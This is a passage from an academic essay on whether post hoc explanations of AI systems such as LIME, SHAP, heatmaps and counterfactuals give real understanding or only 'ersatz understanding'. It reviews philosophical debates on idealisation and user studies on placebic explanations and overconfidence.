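Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, took this as an attack on understanding itself. In his reply to Trout, *Making sense of understanding* (2004), he argued that understanding does matter for science if it is seen as practical rather than as a feeling. He agreed that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding, but held that scientists need the skills to work with a theory. The podcast Brain Inspired, which has interviewed de Regt, gives the example of predicting roughly what will happen without doing the calculations. De Regt calls a theory intelligible when scientists can use it in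 this way. In a later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he proposes that a phenomenon is scientifically understood if it has an explanation that uses an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent.

Trout answered that de Regt had misread him. He said he had never claimed that understanding was useless and had attacked only counterfeit understanding, which he had distinguished from the genuine kind.

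De Regt and Trout therefore agree that feeling you understand something does not show that you do, which is the point that matters most for ersatz understanding. They disagree about whether an explanation also has to be usable. De Regt seems to be right that it does, at least if the aim is for a particular person to understand something. A printout of a neural network's weights is perfectly accurate but useless to nearly everyone. But Trout is right that usability cannot make up for inaccuracy. A straight line that misstates the admission rule misleads the applicant so effectively because it is easy to use.

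Not everyone separates understanding from experience so sharply. The volume containing *Understanding in science and beyond* (2025) includes a defence of de Regt's theory alongside chapters that develop an account of understanding based on conscious experience. But even if some experience is part of understanding, it does not follow that having the experience is enough to understand.

### How the feeling can end an inquiry

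In *The seductions of clarity* (Nguyen, 2021), C. Thi Nguyen explains why it might be dangerous to have the feeling without the understanding. His argument has three steps:

1. People have limited time and far more information than they can assess. They need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough about something, and one signal they use is the feeling of clarity. Confusion tells them to keep going, and clarity tells them that they can stop.
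2. The feeling can occur without understanding. This has to be possible if it is to work as a shortcut, because making sure that one really understood would take the long investigation that the shortcut is supposed to avoid.
3. So anyone who can produce the feeling in other people can get them to stop inquiring before they find the flaws in what they have accepted.

Nguyen calls the first step a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work, and supports it mainly by showing that it would explain a range of observations by psychologists, sociologists and historians. For example, psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font. This shows that people treat ease of thinking as a sign of truth, but not that it leads them to stop investigating important matters. Nguyen accepts that it may seem implausible that they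 would stop if ease is all they feel.

He thinks a fuller imitation of understanding would be more effective. When people come to understand something, scattered facts suddenly fit together, and afterwards they can explain new cases quickly and easily. A manipulator can produce both experiences with a simple system of ideas that has a ready explanation for everything. This is easier with a false system than a true one, because someone who doesn't care about accuracy can change the content until it feels as clear as possible. The imitation doesn't need to be very thorough, since it only has to last until people stop investigating.

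Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use to measure things like quality of life, but the argument applies fairly directly to explanations of AI systems. LIME's short lists are easy to read, but if Nguyen is right, their brevity may also lead people to think they have read enough. Nobody has to intend this. Nguyen points out that an environment can exploit people's weaknesses by accident, as an excellent pastry shop does when it makes healthy eating hard.

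He also thinks the danger is greater where mistakes are hard to see. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges will find out when her bridges fall, but someone with a bad theory of morality may never find out. Loan decisions are more like morality in this respect. If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, the loan is never made, so neither the bank nor the applicant sees the mistake.

Trout recommends that scientists ignore the feeling of understanding. Nguyen replies that this advice suits scientific communities, which can test an explanation over many years, but not individuals who have to stop investigating and make a decision by the end of the day. Relying on the feeling of clarity is therefore not necessarily lazy or careless, though people can still be more suspicious of it in areas where they get little feedback.

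### Four cases

To classify someone's state of mind, we need to know both what she can do with the system and what she thinks she can do. A gap between the two is ersatz understanding only if an explanation caused it.

A doctor shows a patient his chest X-ray with a heatmap that highlights part of the left lung, and tells him that the system found signs of pneumonia there. She doesn't know whether the output would have been different if the shadow had been smaller or the image had come from another scanner. If she believes she knows why the system flagged him, she has ersatz understanding, but if she realises that she is only telling him where the colours are, she is just ignorant of how the system works.

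Her medical knowledge may strengthen the false impression. She knows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so she can easily think of a reason why that patch would matter, and then assume that it was the system's reason. But the heatmap could also give her some real ability to assess an output. If it highlighted a printed label in the corner of the image, she would have good grounds to doubt the output, even though she still couldn't predict the next one.

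A loan officer has watched a black-box system decide thousands of applications and can now guess its decision nine times out of ten, although nobody has ever explained it to her. She has at least a partial understanding of the system, but may not be able to put it into words. Ylikoski accepts that such tacit understanding can be enough for prediction and control, though science requires people to be able to state what they know.

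How much she understands depends on how she makes her predictions. Suppose the model uses income but not postcode, and she has learned to expect refusals from certain poor neighbourhoods. Her predictions will be good because income and postcode are correlated. But if an applicant asks whether moving house would help, she will wrongly say yes. She can predict the model's decisions without much functional understanding of it, since she doesn't know which changes to an application would change the decision. If she thinks she does know, she is overconfident, but her overconfidence is not ersatz understanding because it did not come from an explanation.

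An engineer has a complete copy of a large neural network. She can run it on any input, so in a sense she can answer every what-if question. Ylikoski would not object to her using a computer for this, since he thinks scientists rightly rely on tools outside their heads. But she can answer only one question at a time. She doesn't know in general what the network responds to, so she doesn't know which of the billions of possible questions would reveal a fault. She also fails de Regt's test, because she cannot tell even roughly what the network will do without running it.

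The engineer has partial understanding. She knows how the network was built and trained, how each unit calculates its output and how to change the weights, none of which the loan officer knows. The loan officer may still be better at predicting what the network will do with an ordinary application, because people can know a good deal about the parts without having much functional understanding, and vice versa. The engineer has a false impression only if she assumes that having all the weights means understanding the network.

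A patient takes a drug for high blood pressure because his doctor prescribed it and a regulator approved it. He doesn't know how it works and doesn't think he does. His trust is still reasonable if the regulator required good trials and would act on reports of harm. Trout warns that wanting to understand things personally can make people reluctant to accept true claims, and a patient who refused every drug he couldn't explain would be worse off. Trout also suggests that understanding may belong to a community, so the patient can benefit from what pharmacologists collectively know.

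A patient with good reason to take a drug might watch an advertisement in which a cartoon pill "restores the body's natural balance" and come away thinking he knows how the drug works. He then has ersatz understanding of the drug, but it works as well as before and he still has good reason to take it. If a patient trusts an AI device that nobody has tested properly but doesn't claim to understand it, he has no ersatz understanding. His trust is still unreasonable, because he has no evidence that the device works.

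## Can a simplified explanation that is strictly false give real understanding?

Babic and colleagues object that a post hoc explanation only approximates the black box. The main philosophical defence of such explanations builds on the fact that people learn a great deal from scientific theories that are also only approximately true.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant). Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. No real gas is like that, and philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Someone who knows the law can still correctly predict that halving a gas's volume at a constant temperature will roughly double its pressure.

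The ideal gas law is accurate only within limits. The more complicated van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre tank, the two formulas give pressures that differ by less than 1%. In a half-litre tank, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40.

### Páez on models that are "true enough"

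Philosophers of science have usually held that an explanation must be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thinks nobody can meet this condition for a deep neural network, because nobody can trace its successes and failures to particular paths through its layers. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which he thinks does not require complete truth. An underground map, for example, distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but passengers can use it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who says a model can be "true enough" for one purpose and not for another.

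Many philosophers accept that a simplified explanation that is strictly false can help someone understand a whole subject, but not why a particular thing happened. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. He clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to deny that the engineer understands why the bridge collapsed.

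Both examples seem right. The errors in Newton's theory are too small to matter to a bridge, whereas the homeowner is wrong about what he wants to know. If a bank's model refused someone because of her postcode, an explanation that mentions only her income is like the story about the vandals.

Páez wants a surrogate model to fit the black box closely, come with clear information about its limitations, and be understandable to its intended users in the time they have. Meeting all three conditions at once can be hard. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that a simple surrogate may misrepresent a strongly nonlinear model.

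He doesn't defend every post hoc method. He thinks LIME and heatmaps give only functional understanding, and that settling for this means partly giving up on explaining why a model does what it does. He prefers surrogates that approximate how the model works, such as decision trees. But this contrast is doubtful, since a decision tree fitted to a black box's outputs doesn't reveal the black box's inner workings either.

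### Fleisher and the "rationalization objection"

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends LIME itself. He calls the argument of Babic and colleagues the "rationalization objection" and reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Post hoc explanations consist of models that compute a different function from the black box.
2. These models are imperfectly faithful to the black box, and sometimes make different predictions.
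3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
4. So post hoc explanations don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher leaves out the claim that users get a false impression of understanding, because he thinks the argument is stronger without it. A successful reply to his version would therefore not answer that claim.

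He accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3, because the ideal gas law differs from real gases in both ways and still helps people understand them. Some idealisations are much further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. To explain how this habit could have evolved, biologists model it as a game in which pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to help each other. The model falsely assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how bats benefit in the long run from returning favours.

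According to Fleisher, idealisations are useful because they simplify a model, flag factors that make no difference, and focus attention on one causal pattern by setting others aside. He argues that LIME does all three because it produces a short weighted sum, leaves out unimportant features, and concentrates on small changes to the input, which people are most likely to be able to make.

He admits that these are only signs of a good idealisation, since anyone can invent a simple model that is false. He also grants that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter most, and that successful uses of such methods may be fairly rare now. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle, and he seems to be right, so premise 3 is false as a general claim.

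The comparison with flagging is weaker. Flagging works because any competent user recognises the falsehood. Physicists know that molecules attract each other, so when they see a model without attraction, they infer that the attraction is too small to matter. A loan applicant whose LIME list leaves out her postcode can't infer the same about the postcode. It may have had no effect, a real effect that was too small to make the list, or an effect that appears only with larger changes. Fleisher's account allows an explanation to omit things that don't matter, and also to omit things that do matter in order to focus on something else. The applicant can't tell which has happened.

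### Sullivan's conditions

The Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later had to remove the simplification. In *SIDEs*, short for "successful idealizations or deceptive explanations", Sullivan (2024) contrasts this case with the ideal gas law and asks whether explanations of AI systems are more like the gas law or the nitrogen model. A deceptive explanation in this sense needn't involve a deceiver. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) also includes explanations that mislead people by accident.

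Sullivan thinks an idealisation succeeds if it meets four conditions, which also have to fit together:

- **Purpose.** The explanation has an appropriate purpose in its setting, such as helping people understand a decision or telling them what to change.
- **Practice.** There is a good justification for this way of simplifying, and it suits the purpose.
- **Ideals and rules.** Developers have turned the standards of that practice into a test, and the explanation method passes it.
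- **Presentation.** Users know what the explanation is for and how limited it is.

She concentrates on a practice called minimalist idealisation, in which scientists distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this standard at low pressure, where the attraction between molecules hardly affects the outcome. For AI, she considers three possible rules. If b is the black box and e is the explanation model, they are:

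- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the features of a case and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. In other words, removing those features doesn't change the black box's decision.
- **Probability:** whichever rule the developers choose holds with a probability above some threshold t.

A surrogate could satisfy the map rule while relying on different features than the black box does. The probability rule might be good enough for a developer looking for faults, but a person who has been refused a loan usually wants the actual reason, not the most probable one. The elimination rule is therefore the most useful for someone who wants to understand a single decision.

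### Testing LIME

LIME fails the map rule. In tests Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. But this rule is too strict for LIME, which is designed to be accurate only near one case.

Elimination is a fairer test. Suppose LIME attributes a refusal to low income and two missed payments. The bank can replace the applicant's other details with typical values, in every combination, and rerun the model each time. If every run gives a refusal, the details LIME left out made no difference to this decision.

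The bank has to test combinations because features can hide each other's effects. Suppose the model refuses people with this income and payment record if they have either changed jobs or moved house in the past year, and this applicant has done both. Changing either detail alone makes no difference, so each looks irrelevant, but changing both would get her the loan. With ten omitted details there are 1,023 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With 30 there are over a billion, so the bank would have to test only a sample.

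Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested explanations in this way. She takes it as a bad sign that Slack and colleagues hid the most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. But they set out to fool these methods, so their result shows that LIME can fail without showing how often it fails on ordinary models.

Passing the elimination test isn't enough to make an explanation good. A list of every feature would pass because it leaves nothing to eliminate, so the list has to be short too. The test also doesn't check the weights LIME gives the listed features.

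LIME could meet the presentation condition, but a bare list of factors doesn't. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends that developers report how they defined the neighbourhood, state the fraction of test cases in which the local fit was acceptable, and flag regions where a surrogate for the whole model is unreliable. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that its explanation holds only for income changes of up to £2,000.

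### Testing a heatmap

The elimination test applies to a heatmap, but the map rule doesn't, because a heatmap makes no predictions. A hospital could blank out everything outside the highlighted part of a chest X-ray and check whether the system still reports pneumonia. If it does, the doctor learns that the highlighted patch was enough to produce this output.

Gradient heatmaps may well fail this test, because they measure the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, not the effect of removing a region. Suppose a shadow on the lung is so large that the score for pneumonia has levelled off near its maximum. Small changes to the shadow then hardly affect the score, so the heatmap may not highlight it, even though the system would no longer report pneumonia if the shadow were gone. The test can also mislead, because a mostly blank X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, and the output may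 change for that reason alone.

Whether the heatmap is good enough also depends on what the doctor wants to know. A heatmap that passes the test can help show whether the system relied on a label in the corner, but, as Rudin objected, it can't show how the system used the shadow.

### Using several methods together

Chemists use two incompatible models of how atoms bond because each captures something the other misses. Sullivan suggests that developers could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, so that no single method has to meet such a high standard. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) argue that an explanation is trustworthy only if different methods agree on it and each method also gives consistent results in related cases. They require consistency as well as agreement because the methods might all agree on a wrong explanation.

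LIME and SHAP work in similar ways, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. In experiments by Slack and colleagues, attacks designed for SHAP also affected LIME. Sullivan also warns that giving people several explanations at once can confuse them, and suspects that doing so may only be useful to engineers who are auditing a model.

### Questions about the model and questions about the world

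A counterfactual can be true of a model and still be bad advice. Suppose a bank correctly tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £5,000 more. She changes jobs to earn the extra money, but the model also gives higher scores to people who have stayed in the same job, and the bank refuses her again. Sullivan points out that such advice depends on how things such as pay and job changes are connected in the world, as well as on how the model works.

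She therefore thinks developers may simplify differently when they want to give advice. They may even leave out the main reason for a decision if it is something the applicant can't change, such as race. But they must then make clear that they are giving advice, not explaining the decision.

Scientists face a similar problem when they use AI to study nature. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) imagine a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation. They argue that a scientist with both still couldn't conclude that nature works the way the model does. A barometer predicts storms quite well, but an accurate account of its mechanism doesn't explain what causes storms. Oh and Jin accept that explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses about the world, as long as scientists can check them against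 established theory or new experiments.

### Functional understanding in medicine

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on more practical grounds. They argue that approximations can improve functional understanding, and cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. They say that doctors who can make such predictions have some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its outputs. They also cite studies in which heatmaps made experts more accurate, though people can make better decisions without understanding a system any better.

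They quote Páez in support, which is slightly odd because he thinks functional understanding falls well short of what researchers should aim for. He even denies that people who change inputs and watch the outputs are doing genuine counterfactual reasoning, which he thinks requires theoretical knowledge of how the model works. It seems more natural to say, as Hatherley and colleagues do, that a doctor who can correctly predict how the output would change understands something about the system. But Páez is right to worry that patterns in past data may not hold for new data.

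### Does human rationalisation excuse the machine's?

Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgements, and that people confidently rely on these reasons anyway. Human explanations can also be biased and make people overconfident, and Hatherley and colleagues see no clear reason to hold post hoc explanations to a higher standard in this respect. They draw on Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), who worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people expect too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are.

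In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that these systems should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because perhaps people should be more transparent too. A manager might reject a job applicant because she is pregnant but tell her that she lacks experience. A bank can't excuse a false explanation of a refusal by pointing out that managers do this.

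People may well have an ersatz understanding of each other. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on researchers who conclude that we delude ourselves into thinking we understand human decision-makers. If they are right, the problem is more widespread than Babic and colleagues suggested, but just as serious.

Still, a reason can often be a good one even if it doesn't describe how someone reached a judgement. A radiologist might recognise pneumonia at a glance and then point to a shadow to justify her diagnosis. Her colleagues can check whether the shadow is there and whether it indicates pneumonia, so it hardly matters whether the shadow prompted her diagnosis. A heatmap can similarly draw a doctor's attention to a shadow that she then assesses for herself, but this gives her evidence about the patient rather than an understanding of the system.

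The real reason matters more when someone wants to know what would change the decision. In an example from Hatherley and colleagues, a manager turns down a proposal to improve an organisation's technical infrastructure. He says there isn't enough money, but his real reason is that he worries about how the changes would affect his role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind.

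The comparison also overlooks a difference between people and machines. Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people who give reasons for a decision often then act in ways that fit those reasons. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of missed payments may feel bound to treat the next applicant the same way. Running LIME on a black box doesn't change its later decisions. Peters thinks people may therefore mistakenly expect from AI explanations the consistency they can reasonably expect from human ones. People don't always act on the reasons they give, as the manager who blames the budget shows, but this difference is one reason to demand more of machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also defend higher transparency standards for algorithms in some kinds of situation.

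Human rationalisation therefore doesn't excuse machine rationalisation. In both cases, a reason that only supports a conclusion can be harmless if people can check it for themselves, but it becomes objectionable when they rely on it to understand why the decision was made or what would change it.

### A condition both sides could accept

Critics and defenders of post hoc explanations could agree that an explanation gives someone real understanding of a particular question about a system if it lets her answer that question correctly, and not just by luck. They could also agree that it gives her ersatz understanding if she thinks it answers more than it does.

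Average applicants can use the straight line in the law school example to estimate fairly accurately what grades they need, but anyone who takes it for the school's whole admission rule has ersatz understanding. Fleisher could accept this, because he thinks understanding comes in degrees and idealised models work only within limits. Babic and colleagues could accept it too, since they allow that researchers can learn from approximations they go on to test. The two sides would still disagree about how often people overestimate what an explanation covers, which needs to be tested by experiment.

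## Do explanations of AI systems make people overrate what they understand?

Babic and colleagues cited no experiment in which explanations of AI systems gave people a false impression of understanding. But psychologists already knew that people overrate how well they understand much simpler things. Since 2019, several teams have looked for a similar effect in people who use AI systems.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

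In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things work.
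4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

The later ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth and measured it by the drop in ratings. For example, someone might rate her understanding of zips at 5, discover that she can't say how the slider joins the teeth, and lower her rating to 3.

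The drop in ratings may reflect more than overconfidence. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggest that people may misunderstand the first rating question. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who rates her understanding of zips at 5 may mean only, and correctly, that she can use one. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* adds that trying to explain something unrelated also exposes the illusion, so the drop can't come entirely from noticing specific gaps in what one knows about zips.

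This illusion is also not ersatz understanding, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their understanding before anyone had explained anything to them.

Research on teaching is closer to the case of AI. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) compared physics students who only watched an explainer video with students who also had to apply its content to a new situation. Immediately afterwards, the students who had done the extra task overrated their understanding less. The paper also describes earlier work in which students watched explanations that presented common misconceptions as correct science, and then thought they understood the topic well. These students, like the law school applicant with the straight line, may have perfectly understood an explanation that was wrong.

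### Explanations that contain no information

People might also accept an explanation just because it has the form of one. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked 120 people at a library copier for permission to go first, giving no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the placebic reason and 94% with the real one, but when it was large, the placebic reason made no difference.

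In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with different reasons, Folkes ran two more copier experiments that failed to reproduce the result. People agreed less often when the reason was something like not wanting to wait, which suggests that they were listening to the reason. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) points out that the original groups for small favours had only 15 or 16 people each. Across small and large favours, the placebic reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The original copier study is therefore weak evidence even about favours, and it did not measure what anyone understood.

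Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on what looked like an AI system. Thirty people with a background in IT used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, and ten got placebic ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got "real" explanations, which mentioned things like calorie needs and how certain the system was.

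Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations felt that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and only two of the ten given none. Trust was also higher in both groups with explanations. Four people in each of these groups chose a salad that the app recommended but the mother disliked, while nobody without an explanation did.

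The placebic explanations contained nothing to learn from, so the people who read them had no good reason to feel that they understood more. Eiband and colleagues did not, however, test what any participant had understood. The recommendations were part of a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the real explanations described calculations that never took place. The study's main weakness is its size. With ten people in each group, Eiband and colleagues only describe the answers and do not test whether the differences are statistically significant.

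### Rating, testing and rating again

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to SHAP. They trained a black box made of 100 decision trees to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment, using seven facts about each borrower. They then showed 107 people online a table of 16 loan requests with the model's predictions. Later they shaded each cell red or blue to show how far that fact had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could load more requests and try out invented borrowers. They rated their understanding of the model five times:

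| Stage | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After answering eight questions about what it would predict | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many answers were right | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised participants' ratings of their own understanding, but participants then answered only 2.66 of the eight questions correctly on average. Random guessing would have given 1.86. After seeing their results, 72% rated their understanding lower than they had just after the explanations.

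Writing an explanation barely affected these ratings, although it usually exposes the illusion. In a separate group of 40 people who took part in video calls with a moderator, the average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write down how the model worked. They had also spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, whereas the online participants had spent less than four. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects the illusion only for people willing to put in the effort.

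Six people in the moderated group thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the false impression arises. SHAP showed them how each feature had affected particular predictions, and they turned this into general rules. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, which ignored other features that mattered, such as gender. Some assumed that if having more dependents raised the risk in one case, it would always do so. When they found exceptions, they called the AI illogical instead of doubting their rule.

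It is less clear how much of the overrating came from the explanations. If the final rating of 3.64 is roughly accurate, participants overrated their understanding by about 1.1 points after seeing the explanations, but they had already overrated it by about 0.7 points before seeing any, when they gave themselves 4.33. The explanations added only the remaining 0.4 points, and some of that may have been justified if participants learned something from them. Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone who had seen only the predictions, so we can't tell. The final rating may also be too low, since participants had just found out that they had done badly.

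### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Suppose a group of loan officers rate their understanding of a black box at 3 out of 7 and can correctly predict 4 of its next 10 decisions. They then read some explanations of its past decisions. An experiment might find any of the following:

- **The explanations fail to teach.** The officers still predict only 4 decisions out of 10.
- **Ratings fail to detect this.** Another group reads better explanations and can then predict 8 decisions out of 10, but both groups give the same ratings. A survey would not reveal which explanations worked.
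- **Ratings rise above what people learned.** The officers still predict only 4 decisions out of 10, but now rate their understanding at 5.

Only this last kind of rise is strictly ersatz understanding. If the officers learn nothing and still rate themselves at 3, the explanations have wasted their time but not misled them. If good and bad explanations get the same ratings, this might be because people with good explanations underrate what they learned.

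A full test for ersatz understanding needs four measurements: ratings and predictions from people with an explanation, and ratings and predictions from people without one. Eiband and colleagues compared ratings with and without explanations but did not measure predictions. Chromik and colleagues took every measurement except predictions from people who had not seen explanations.

### Learning when to claim a pension

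Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared informative explanations with placebic ones and tested what people had learned. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, which pays more per month to those who claim later. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each answer.

A third of the participants got no further help. The others got either placebic or informative messages from an "AI agent". If the best filing age was 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run, which only restates the answer. The informative message was that people with long lifespans should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without help and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

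In the test, people who had received informative explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received placebic explanations and 2.87 years for those who had received none. Informative explanations were significantly better than placebic ones (p = .0025), but their advantage over no explanation was not quite significant (p = .07). The informative group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups, where answers off by four or more years earned nothing. So the informative explanations probably taught people something, but the improvement over no explanation was only about four months.

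Shymanski and colleagues showed that the two groups with messages were similarly satisfied with the agent, with average ratings less than half a point apart on a seven-point scale. Someone who relied on these ratings would not have noticed that one kind of explanation taught people more than the other.

But being satisfied with an agent is different from feeling that one understands it, and two of the three statements behind this rating were about enjoying the agent. Participants also rated statements closer to the feeling of understanding, such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better". The informative explanations scored somewhat higher on these statements, but the data were too noisy to show whether the groups differed. People who made smaller errors in the test also tended to give higher ratings on these statements, with a correlation of about 0.3.

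Shymanski and colleagues asked all three groups to rate how well the practice had prepared them for the test, and the result seems to count against ersatz understanding. The placebic group did no better in the test than the group without explanations, and did not feel significantly better prepared. However, participants gave these ratings after the program had shown them their error on every test case. Chromik and colleagues' participants lowered their ratings sharply once they had seen their results, so Shymanski and colleagues may have asked too late to find an illusion.

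The study also provides little evidence about explanations of black boxes. The researchers wrote the informative explanations themselves, and those explanations covered the task, not an opaque model. The correct ages came from a public calculator, and participants didn't have to work out how it behaved. The experiment is a good model of a teaching program, but a loan applicant who gets an unfaithful explanation may learn the wrong rule, whereas participants here could at worst learn nothing.

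### The chess study

Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a related experiment in which an agent recommended moves while participants practiced chess puzzles. Some participants also received placebic explanations, such as that the move was the most advantageous, while others received informative ones, such as that the move attacked the king and rook at once with a pawn. On a test without help, the group given informative explanations scored significantly higher than the group given placebic ones, but not significantly higher than the group given none. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, including their ratings of how much the explanations had helped.

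This is weaker evidence than the pension study. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles, mostly to remove people who had not finished or had guessed, which left only 70 people. The screen also blurred whenever a message appeared during practice, which may have annoyed the people who got explanations. But in both experiments, people learned more from informative explanations than from placebic ones, and surveys mostly did not show this difference.

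Shymanski and colleagues expected people to prefer placebic explanations to none, but neither experiment found this. In a study by Bingjie Liu, which they cite, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) showed people a program that classified images and explained its decisions. Participants underestimated the program's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. They were judging the program's accuracy, not their own understanding, but people who notice that an explanation makes no sense are unlikely to come away with ersatz understanding.

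### When explanations do help

Some explanations do improve people's understanding of a model. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin that found this. Chromik and colleagues mention another, by Cheng and colleagues, in which interactive explanations improved both people's ratings of their understanding and their test performance. If both rise together, the higher ratings may be reasonable.

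The form of an explanation may also matter. A counterfactual usually gives a single point, for example that a program's valuation of a house would have been €50,000 lower if the living area had been 92 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, say 88 to 97 square metres, which might give people a better idea of how the model behaves in general. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) with 236 people, who got no explanations, SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals.

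Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and any explanation they were given. Those with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer to the true prices than those without explanations, but those with SHAP scores or single-point counterfactuals did not. Röber and colleagues take this as evidence that intervals improve people's understanding of the model. But accuracy did not differ significantly among the three kinds of explanation, so the result doesn't establish that intervals are better than single points.

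It is also doubtful that this task measures understanding of the model. Someone can estimate a price more accurately by staying closer to a good prediction, and in a later part of the experiment the people with interval counterfactuals chose to rely on the AI more often. Between these two parts, participants took a more direct test, guessing what the AI would predict for 20 more houses. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the groups. After each guess, everyone saw the AI's actual prediction, and people who saw only these examples learned to predict the AI's output about as well as those who also saw explanations.

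Röber and colleagues did not ask people how well they thought they understood the model, so their study can't show whether anyone overrated their understanding. Their review of earlier work on single-point counterfactuals is more suggestive. These explanations improved people's performance in some experiments but not in others, yet people seemed to rate them as useful or satisfying fairly consistently. We would expect this pattern if explanations often produce ersatz understanding, but also if people simply like getting explanations.

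### How many studies show ersatz understanding?

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found clear overconfidence. The researchers trained four AI agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a picture of the game with an explanation of what one of the agents was doing, and asked which goal that agent had. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

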